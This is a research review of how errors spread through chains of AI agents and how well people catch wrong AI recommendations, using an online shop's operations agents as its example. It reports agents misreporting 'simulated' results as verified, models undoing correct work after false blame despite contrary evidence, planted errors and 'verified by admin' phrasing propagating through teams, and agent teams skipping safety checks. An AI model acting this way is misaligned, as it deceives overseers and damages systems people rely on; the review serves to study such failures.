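A second monitor can screen out most false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Suppose the shop's agents act only when a second monitor, with the same error rates, confirms an alarm. With independent errors, it would confirm about 98 of the 99 true alarms but only 10 of the 999 false ones, so 91% of repairs would address a real fault instead of 9%. But if both monitors read the same faulty sensor, the second confirms every false alarm that the sensor causes.

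Most arguments for redundancy also assume that errors are independent. If two reviewing agents each miss 10% of bad changes independently, together they miss 1%, and three miss 0.1%. But suppose all of them miss the same 5% of bad changes because the monitoring data lack the measurement needed to detect them. Each agent still misses 10% overall, but two together now miss about 5.3%, and adding more agents cannot bring the figure below 5%. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the difference.

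Majority votes also fail to correct errors that agents share. In an example by Niu and colleagues, each of 17 independent opinions is right 65% of the time, but the majority is right 90% of the time. If the 17 agents always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 65% of the time, and the other 16 opinions add confidence without improving accuracy. Wang gives the equivalent result for agents with authority to act. If they share a defect that has a 1% chance of occurring and always causes a catastrophe when it occurs, the total risk of catastrophe is at least 1%, however safe each agent is otherwise.

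Agents can miss the same errors because they run on the same model, learned from similar data or read the same logs. In a chain, the later agent may also see only what the earlier one passed on. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes how a false statement becomes harder to check once an agent has used it in a calculation. In its four-agent pipeline, the first check let 25% of errors through, the next 48% and the last 89%. Multiplying those rates gives an expected survival rate of 10.6%, but 16.2% of errors got through all three checks. The shop's deployment agent has the same difficulty checking "24 gigabytes" when it receives the figure without the readings behind it.

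### Normal accidents

All these calculations require knowing which parts affect which. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that for some technologies nobody can know this well enough. He called interactions complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Coupling is tight when one event quickly forces the next, leaving operators little time or slack to intervene. In a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often.

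Perrow's leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling. Perrow doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also argued that managers cannot fully provide both the freedom to improvise on the spot that complex interactions need and the strict central procedures that tight coupling needs.

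Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, responded by studying high-reliability organisations, which had far fewer serious accidents than their hazards would suggest. In 1987, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, and related studies covered air traffic control and nuclear power. Carrier crews followed rank and procedure in quiet periods, but when the pace rose, authority moved to whoever knew most about a problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations. The crews also trained constantly, checked one another's work and treated reports of mistakes as useful.

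Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of near-accidents behind an apparently excellent safety record, and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's view better. A clean record cannot settle the dispute, because it may reflect either good organisation or luck.

The Berkeley research is less reassuring for a chain of operations agents than it first appears, because the carriers' methods depend on people who watch the work and can stop it, and an unreviewed chain removes those people. But cloud operators can loosen the coupling, which reactor designers mostly can't do. If the shop makes its cost agent wait an hour before shrinking a machine, it pays an hour's rent on the larger machine, but the readings have time to catch up and an engineer has time to object.

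## What do experiments with chained AI agents show?

Several research teams have measured how often one language model corrects another's mistake and how often it passes the mistake on. Their tests mostly use exam questions, web searches and programming exercises rather than operations work, and some use models that are now well behind the best. But they show which features of a chain make an error more likely to persist.

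### Three models in a row

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak gave multiple-choice questions to chains of three models. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw the proposal and answered the question, and a critic reviewed the result. The chains used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations, some with three copies of one model. There were 263 questions from standardised exams, 127 on programming and 283 on formal logic.

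Each combination ran with two kinds of handoff. A simple handoff passed on only the question and the current answer. A structured handoff also checked each output and put it in a consistent format. Structured handoffs gave higher accuracy in 17 of the 24 comparisons, lower in five and the same in two. The largest gain was for three copies of Claude on the programming questions, from 61.4% to 97.6%.

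Most of that gain can't have come from the handoffs. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly alone, as the planner in a structured chain, and in a chain of three copies of itself.

| Questions | Model | Alone | As planner | Three copies, simple | Three copies, structured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exams | GPT-4o | 43.7 | 59.5 | 57.4 | 77.2 |
| Exams | Claude | 58.2 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
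| Exams | Gemini | 92.4 | 92.7 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Programming | GPT-4o | 69.3 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 |
| Programming | Claude | 53.5 | 96.1 | 61.4 | 97.6 |
| Programming | Gemini | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Logic | GPT-4o | 67.5 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| Logic | Claude | 79.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| Logic | Gemini | 84.5 | 84.8 | 81.3 | 85.2 |

The planner sees only the question, so it answers before any handoff takes place. On the programming questions, Claude was right 54% of the time alone but 96% of the time as a planner, probably because the planner's instructions or answer format suited the questions better. The two later copies added less than two points. Three copies of GPT-4o finished where the planner had started on both the programming and the logic questions. (The planner figures average two or three combinations, so small differences mean little.)

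On the standardised exams, models later in the chain corrected many errors. A GPT-4o planner got about 40% of the questions wrong. The final error rate fell to 9% with Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, but only to 23% when GPT-4o filled both of those roles.

The study's published repair rates, about 1% to 10%, understate this effect because they appear to be shares of all the exam questions, not only of the wrong inputs. If so, Claude as executor corrected 79 of about 160 wrong plans, or roughly half, and spoiled only 2 of more than 600 correct ones. As a critic, the same model corrected 16 answers and spoiled 10. A critic at the end of a chain has fewer errors left to fix, so the errors it introduces offset a larger share of its corrections.

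The structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model. They also raised the typical response time from about 2 seconds to 20 or more in the slower settings.

### How a planted error spreads

An error can enter a chain when one agent hands work to another. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had specialists label the messages between agents in 824 execution logs. In 36.8% of the faulty handoffs, one agent passed on a wrong or malformed result. In 29.1% it left out a necessary detail, and in 27.3% the two agents used the same words for different things. In the remaining 6.8%, an agent received a task it was not equipped to do. In the online shop, the diagnosing agent might leave out "outside trading hours", or write "the cache" when the database has two caches.

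Xie and colleagues tested how a single planted error spreads through teams of agents built with six popular frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data-source migration into the first agent's system instructions, then recorded which of the team's three or four agents relied on it. In five frameworks, every agent relied on it in every run, and in the sixth, an average of 89% did. The error spread even in teams that had an agent to review the others' work.

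Models give system instructions more weight than ordinary messages, so this test shows how far an error spreads once the first agent has accepted it, not how readily agents accept one. A second test inserted false claims as ordinary messages, with 60 runs for each framework and type of task. A bare claim affected the final result in at most 12% of runs, except in one framework on maths problems, where it did so in 47%.

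The same kind of claim was much more likely to affect the final result when it included a phrase such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin". It did so in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. An attacker would choose such wording deliberately, but an honest recommendation can have the same effect, because a repair plan from the company's official diagnosing agent carries authority even if the diagnosis is wrong.

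How far an error spread also depended heavily on where it started. Two of the frameworks have a central supervisor that directs the other agents. An error that began with the supervisor reached the whole team, but one that began with a worker had an infection rate of 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. A diagnosing agent that sends its findings to several other systems is in the same position as the supervisor.

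Xie and colleagues also argue that a team of agents becomes harder to correct as its work progresses. When they intervened at the second, fourth and sixth steps, the team had accumulated 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work based on the error. This measure counts work done before the correction, so it would grow with delay even if every correction worked immediately. It shows how much work there is to undo, but not whether late corrections fail.

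### When later agents weaken an error

A chain can also remove errors. Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 three-model chains on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, and compared each agent's claims with those of the agent before it. Unsupported claims became less common from the first answer to the last, but factual accuracy fell by two points.

Agents corrected 35% of the claims, weakened another 19%, passed on 21% with the error intact, and made 7% worse. They also deleted 11% and introduced errors into another 4% that had been correct. The deletions help explain why accuracy fell along with the number of unsupported claims. In operations, an agent revising a diagnosis might delete the only mention that a new query could also be the cause.

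Some of the improvement probably came from the choice of models. Judging by the averages, GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main runs, and Llama 3 70B always finished the three-model chains. In a separate comparison of six orders, chains that ended with Llama had the fewest unsupported claims, with scores of 0.263 and 0.271. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 but were about two points more accurate. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first, so starting from other models' drafts still seems to have helped it.

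### Evidence that agents did not use

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of them on questions that required web searches, files or code. A language model read each run in full and recorded where the first relevant mistake appeared, how it spread, and whether anything in the run contradicted it.

The mistake typically entered less than a fifth of the way through a run. Agents then reused the mistaken belief or result a median of five times before the failure became visible. About 42% of the mistakes were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent invented something, such as a lookup that never took place. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the team never saw the real question.

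In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicted the mistake before the failure showed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41, no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. The agents often changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. For example, an operations agent that wrongly blames memory for a fault might try a restart, then enlarge the cache when that fails.

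These figures cover only failures, as published incident reports do, so they don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. No human annotators repeated the language model's full analysis. In 59% of the runs that already had human labels, the model placed the start of the mistake within one step of where the human label did.

### Correct work undone by a false accusation

In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would damage correct work after being wrongly blamed for a fault. No other experiment so closely resembles one AI system giving another bad advice.

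The benchmark has 365 tasks involving files and local services. Each task starts from correct work, which the agent has either just completed or inherited along with records that explain it. The agent then reads a claim in a message, document or project note that this work caused a later problem, with no explanation of how to fix it. The agent can't access the facts that would confirm or refute the claim, which may be on another company's dashboard, for example. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for those facts. A program measures any damage by replaying a fixed set of events, such as 60 secure connections to a website, and counting how many fail.

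Fourteen recent models, all running in the coding tool Claude Code, damaged correct work at rates ranging from 12.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. In one task, an infrastructure lead blamed an error on a website's certificate setting. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the setting even though it had found that no replacement certificate was available and recognised that the removal would disable secure connections. Three other models kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

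Stronger models generally did less damage, but when they did cause damage, they had often already found the evidence against the accusation. In more than half of Claude Opus 5's damaging runs, the model had already cited evidence that supported the existing work. The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and acted on it.

The damage also depended on where the accusation appeared, how the agent was working and which software it ran in. When the accusation was part of the project's own notes, agents accepted it and made a destructive change in 39.7% of runs. In tasks where the agent delegated work to a subagent, an average of 36% of the replayed events failed, compared with 12% in tasks where it continued a long job. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode, a rival tool.

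Mao and colleagues set the accusations in advance, so no second AI argued back or supplied its own diagnosis. Every accusation was false, so an agent that rejected all criticism would have had a perfect score. An operations agent must also accept correct advice, and this benchmark does not test whether a model that resists false blame would accept it.

### Agreement between models

According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong on one dataset, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For comparison, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time.

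Suppose the shop uses two diagnosing agents and acts only when they agree. Each misdiagnoses about 20% of faults, and both misdiagnose about 12% because some faults are hard for any model. If they give the same wrong diagnosis in 60% of those shared failures, they will agree on a wrong diagnosis for 7.2% of faults and on the right one for 72%. About 9% of the agreed diagnoses will then be wrong, less than half the error rate of a single agent, but the shop will need another way to handle the 21% of faults on which the agents disagree.

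Models can make the same errors without communicating. Agents can also conform, which means that one changes its answer after seeing another's. Asking the agents separately prevents conformity, but they can still make the same errors.

The evidence on conformity is mixed. When Xie and colleagues let every agent read the same conversation, a planted error reached the whole team within three steps. But in Niu and colleagues' test of six copies of Grok, only a third of the other agents adopted a false claim. Wynn and colleagues (cited by Lin and colleagues) found that debate between agents can lower accuracy.

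A message's apparent author may also matter. Mao and colleagues cite a paper by Chen and colleagues whose title states that language models correct others but not themselves. If that holds in operations, an agent may question another agent's guess about the cache but accept the same guess when it appears in its own notes.

### Leaving the check to another agent

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published experiments on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. One explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues looked for a similar effect in teams of cooperating AI agents that had each been safety-trained individually.

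On software and consulting tasks, the teams could act less safely than a single agent, and diffusion of responsibility explained much of the gap. Agents in teams made fewer checks and more often ignored problems or deflected them to others. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. This suggests that a lack of information was not the main cause, because a group chat gives agents more information without making any of them responsible for using it.

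The shop's chain has the same weakness. The diagnosing agent may propose 24 gigabytes assuming that the deployment agent will check the machine's memory, while the deployment agent assumes that the diagnosis already accounted for it. Each assumption is reasonable for an agent that knows only its own role, but together they result in neither agent checking.

### Do extra agents help?

Studies differ on whether chaining agents improves accuracy, partly because they start from different levels of accuracy. In Barrak's tests, three copies of GPT-4o with structured handoffs did far better on the standardised exams than one copy alone. Three copies of Gemini improved little on one copy, with only three more correct answers on the exams, two more on the logic questions and none on the programming questions. This fits the formula for repair and harm.

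Access to evidence can help more than adding another model. Jamshidi and colleagues compared their three-model chain with a single model that could retrieve documents. The chain made fewer unsupported claims, with a score of 0.272 against 0.352, but the single model was more accurate, at 0.815 against 0.769. Lin and colleagues kept the existing agent teams and added a small module that sent a short question when a handoff looked faulty. This raised accuracy by up to 4.69%, with less than 10% extra cost and delay.

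The size of a team and the way it shares work also affect the result. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that agents working independently corrected none of one another's errors and increased errors by 4.6%. Other team structures reduced errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% on financial analysis, where numerical answers were easier to check. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents performed best with seven agents and worse with more. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents without a central coordinator performed best at a smaller size.

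Some reported effects are much larger. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites error-amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. It also derives an upper limit for a simple case in which each agent does a separate part of a job and one uncaught error ruins the whole job. If each of three agents fails 5% of the time, the job fails 14.3% of the time, or 2.9 times as often as a single agent.

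In this model, the factor cannot exceed the number of agents, so a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. A smaller team could reach 17.2 only if its agents made one another's errors worse, or if the researchers measured amplification in another way. The 17.2 figure cannot measure the same thing as a 4.6% increase.

Adding agents can also make a team more capable of causing harm. *Aligning AI Teams* cites evidence from 2024 that teams of agents exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities substantially more often than single agents did. A company that adds agents may get better performance on a task without getting safer behaviour.

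### From exam questions to live operations

Multiple-choice tests probably make repair look easier than it is in an operations chain. Barrak's executor and critic both received the original question, so either could solve it from scratch, whereas a deployment agent may receive only the repair plan. The tests also have an answer key, so a researcher can count every repair and every harm. In a live service, however, engineers may never find out whether an unused alternative would have worked better.

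Agents in operations get some feedback that agents taking an exam do not. Reid and colleagues explain that agents do best in software engineering because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. A deployment agent gets this kind of feedback when a bad setting crashes the database within seconds, but not when a larger cache hides a slow query for several weeks. Repair rates from these experiments may therefore underestimate how often agents would fix the first kind of fault and overestimate how often they would fix the second.

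The experiments also provide little evidence about irreversible damage. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no agent changed a shared or outside system. Mao and colleagues measured damage to working services, but each run took place in an isolated environment they could discard. Neither study included other automated systems reacting to the agents' changes, as the shop's capacity and cost agents would.

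Some of the studies used GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which make many errors that current models would avoid, so rates measured on them are a poor guide to operations in late 2026. Mao and colleagues used models released in 2026, and their results show that skill at diagnosis does not guarantee resistance to bad advice. GPT-5.6 Sol has the best score on the ITBench-AA diagnosis leaderboard, yet it damaged correct work in 48% of its runs after a false accusation.

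## Do people catch wrong recommendations?

Companies often rely on a person to notice and stop a wrong recommendation before it changes a live service. Psychologists tested how well people catch such errors in flight simulators in the 1990s, and later researchers have tested physicians and programmers who receive advice from language models. In most of these studies, people let many errors through and also rejected much correct advice. Hardly any of the studies involved engineers repairing a live service.

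Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error happens when someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In the online shop, an engineer would make one by approving the 24-gigabyte cache while a dashboard shows a new query reading the whole order table. The Amazon and Meta engineers who acted on an AI's bad advice may have made commission errors too. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the automated system did not report it, for example if the slow query never raises an alert and nobody opens the dashboard. A review gate doesn't prevent omission errors, because engineers are only asked to approve changes that a system has proposed.

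### Errors in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight short flights, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events, and six other times it gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

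Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it. The aid was right often enough to outweigh the errors it caused. A company that measured only average performance would be correct to keep such an aid, but it would not learn how few of the aid's mistakes people caught.

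These were students with ten minutes of practice, but experience does not remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through simulated flights with similar opportunities for error. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An engineer who says they checked the logs before approving a change may be making the same honest mistake.

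### Why people miss errors

Accepting advice takes less effort than checking it. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But students with the aid found the task as difficult as students without it did and reported trying as hard, so they were not aware of making less effort.

Too much trust, another common explanation, doesn't fit this experiment well. The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students guessed 82%. They still followed it when it was wrong, perhaps because a person can doubt an adviser in general without doubting a particular piece of advice. Trust did make some difference, since students who thought the aid gave more bad instructions followed fewer of them.

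When an adviser makes fewer mistakes, people can become less likely to catch each one. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias. Suppose the shop's diagnosing agent is wrong in 200 of 1,000 recommendations and engineers catch half of the errors, so 100 get through. A better agent is wrong in only 20, but the engineers now expect it to be right and catch just two, so 18 get through. The shop is much safer than before, but it now depends almost entirely on the agent's accuracy because the engineers' review catches so few errors.

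Divided attention is the most broadly supported explanation for why people miss wrong recommendations. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency (relying on automation to do its job) from adopting its advice without checking, and explained both by how people allocate attention. Someone with several tasks looks less often at the one a machine seems to be handling. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts and novices. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. An engineer on call during a night-time outage may face all three.

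In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can also erode skill. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they don't use. When they do have to take over, the situation is unusual and demands more skill than routine work. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because the machine decides better or faster than a person, nobody can check each decision in real time. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

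An operations engineer who only approves an agent's repairs gets little practice at diagnosing faults. The agent handles the routine ones, so the first incident the engineer has diagnosed in months is one that the agent could not solve. There is less direct evidence for lost skill than for divided attention. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after Polish clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop.

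### Physicians who received wrong advice

Most experiments on wrong advice since the flight simulator studies have been in medicine. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies, focusing on systems that support clinical decisions. In the studies whose results could be combined, wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%.

Individual experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

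The same problem appears with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

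The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages include the three cases with sound advice and the physicians who never looked at the advice. Only about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Wrong advice therefore probably lowered the scores of the physicians who read it by considerably more than 14 points.

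*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a more encouraging randomised trial. General cardiologists judged that 6.5% of responses from the model, AMIE, contained clinically significant hallucinations (statements the model had made up). Cardiologists who oversaw the model usually spotted them, and their assessments had fewer errors overall. They often described the hallucinations as mild. Some were easy to check, such as a heart feature that the scan report did not mention. A reviewer can't find a plausible misreading of real data, such as "cache too small", by looking for that kind of contradiction.

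People also accept wrong recommendations in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, which led to unnecessary drugs in 10%. Security teams have begun to run trials too. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists randomised trials of one AI agent that sorts phishing reports and another that improves access rules. Both are closer to operations than a hospital case.

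In one respect, the medical results probably overstate how well engineers would catch errors, because people tend to miss rare ones. Half of the recommendations given to the misled group of Pakistani physicians were wrong, whereas a good operations agent would err less often. In another respect, the results may understate engineers' performance, because an engineer can query the service, while a physician with a written case cannot run a further test. The effects of a bad repair also sometimes appear within seconds.

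### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents provide the evidence closest to operations, because they ask people to approve commands that take effect immediately. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both Anthropic articles describe auto mode, a feature in which an automated check takes over most of these approvals.

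Many users have stopped reading some or all of the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or change a server. OpenAI also reports that fatigue, lack of expertise, or both lead users to approve commands they don't fully understand.

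Experienced users give agents more freedom. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same study, puts the figure at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Those users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of cases compared with 5% for new users. So they still supervised the agent, but like the operators of Google's cooling plants, they moved from approving each step to watching for trouble.

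Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work in a coding environment. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

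The testers were not working on their own project, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose database is at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a low figure, since auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. But the commands were obviously dangerous, while a wrong repair in operations often looks sensible. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, though the test gives reason to doubt that they will do it well after dozens of routine approvals.

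### What a 97% approval rate shows

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless, because most of an agent's requests are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful engineer rejects all 10, plus 20 harmless ones out of caution. A careless engineer rejects one dangerous request and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careless engineer lets nine dangerous ones through.

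An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but its approval rate can be as high as a person's. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a separate agent can review requests in place of the user, and it approves around 99% of them.

To tell careful approval from careless approval, a company needs to know how many requests were bad and how many of the bad ones people rejected. It could also check whether people reject more requests when the decision matters more. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests they pay attention when they have something substantial to consider. But a user may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the 39% figure does not measure how many errors people catch.

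A perfect record of approvals could mean that every recommendation was sound, or that people approved them without reading them. Microsoft treats such a record as grounds for switching its agent to autonomous mode.

### Correct advice that people reject

People also reject advice they should have taken. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer with sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

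In 171 cases, the physician was wrong and CORA was right. The physicians switched to the correct answer in 110 of these and kept their wrong answer in 61. In 48 cases, the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and the physicians gave up their correct answer in 17. Rejecting good advice led to more than three times as many wrong answers as accepting bad advice, mainly because CORA was usually right when the two disagreed.

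*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians who could use a language model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The physicians may have distrusted its answers or asked it less effective questions, but either way they gained little from a model that did better than they did. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI advice improved physicians' performance, but physicians working with the AI still did not reliably beat the AI alone.

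In operations, rejecting a correct recommendation and approving a wrong one have different consequences. An engineer who rejects a correct rollback may prolong an outage by an hour, while one who approves a wrong deletion may lose data permanently. A company could reasonably accept many unnecessary rejections of irreversible changes, but the same caution about a harmless restart would mostly cause delay.

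### Doubled output and no more reverts

The strongest evidence against the idea that weak review leads to visible damage comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen by a factor of 2.09, and about 90% of them were labelled as written by AI. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

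Human review became much thinner over the same period.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1.0 (baseline) | 2.0 times baseline |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to give, even as they approved more pull requests.

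The steady revert rate therefore can't show that people were catching the errors. The AI's code may have been about as reliable as the code it replaced, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed. Human review may also never have prevented many reverts; He and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and others, *Code reviews do not find bugs*. Reverts are also a coarse measure, because they don't count defects that nobody has noticed yet or that a developer fixes with a new change. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out a slow one.

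Studies differ on whether reviewers scrutinise AI-written code less than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to pass review. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found less review of AI-assisted work in code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and a median of 8.1 percentage points fewer of those with it. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in the open-source projects it studied, developers closed most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI without any explicit review.

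### Training, explanations, accountability and workload

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, some were told that they must, and some were taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

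Only the explanation of the errors helped. Students who received it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by students with ordinary training. They missed as many unannounced problems as the other groups. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error. The co-pilots had arithmetic problems to solve as well as instruments to watch, much as a second approver in operations has other work to do.

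Training may do little for a person who looks at the evidence and still doesn't see the error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes people who missed the error even though they had opened enough information to know that the advice was wrong. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" covers several causes, and that training or new procedures do not address them all. The 20-hour course in Pakistan did not prevent the harm from wrong advice, but every physician in that trial had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

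Explanations can help or harm, depending on their form. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with a visual explanation. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists made the best diagnoses when shown step-by-step reasoning, but were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when shown a list of possible diagnoses.

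Sources can be just as misleading. In the dermatology study, when physicians saw no support in the sources for CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source supported it, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad sources at random, so the second group may also have faced harder questions, but the gap is large. An operations agent that attaches graphs and old tickets to a wrong diagnosis could mislead an engineer in the same way.

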